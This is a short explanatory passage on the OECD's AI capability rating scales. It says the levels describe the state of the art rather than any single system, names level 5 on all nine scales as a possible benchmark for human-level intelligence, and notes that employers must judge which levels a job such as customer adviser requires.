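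The ratings also describe the state of the art across AI, and the OECD warns that a particular system may lack some aspects of a level. Two scales may even be rated at level 3 because of different systems, so there may be no system on the market with both abilities. An employer still has to test the system it intends to use. Some scales also compare AI with average people, while others compare it with experts.

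The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, so a high average would not be enough. Few jobs need anything close to that, and the scales don't show which levels a given job requires. Someone has to decide whether a customer adviser needs level 3 or level 4 in social interaction, how many failures in a thousand conversations are tolerable, and whether a person will take over when the system gets stuck, in which case level 2 may be enough.
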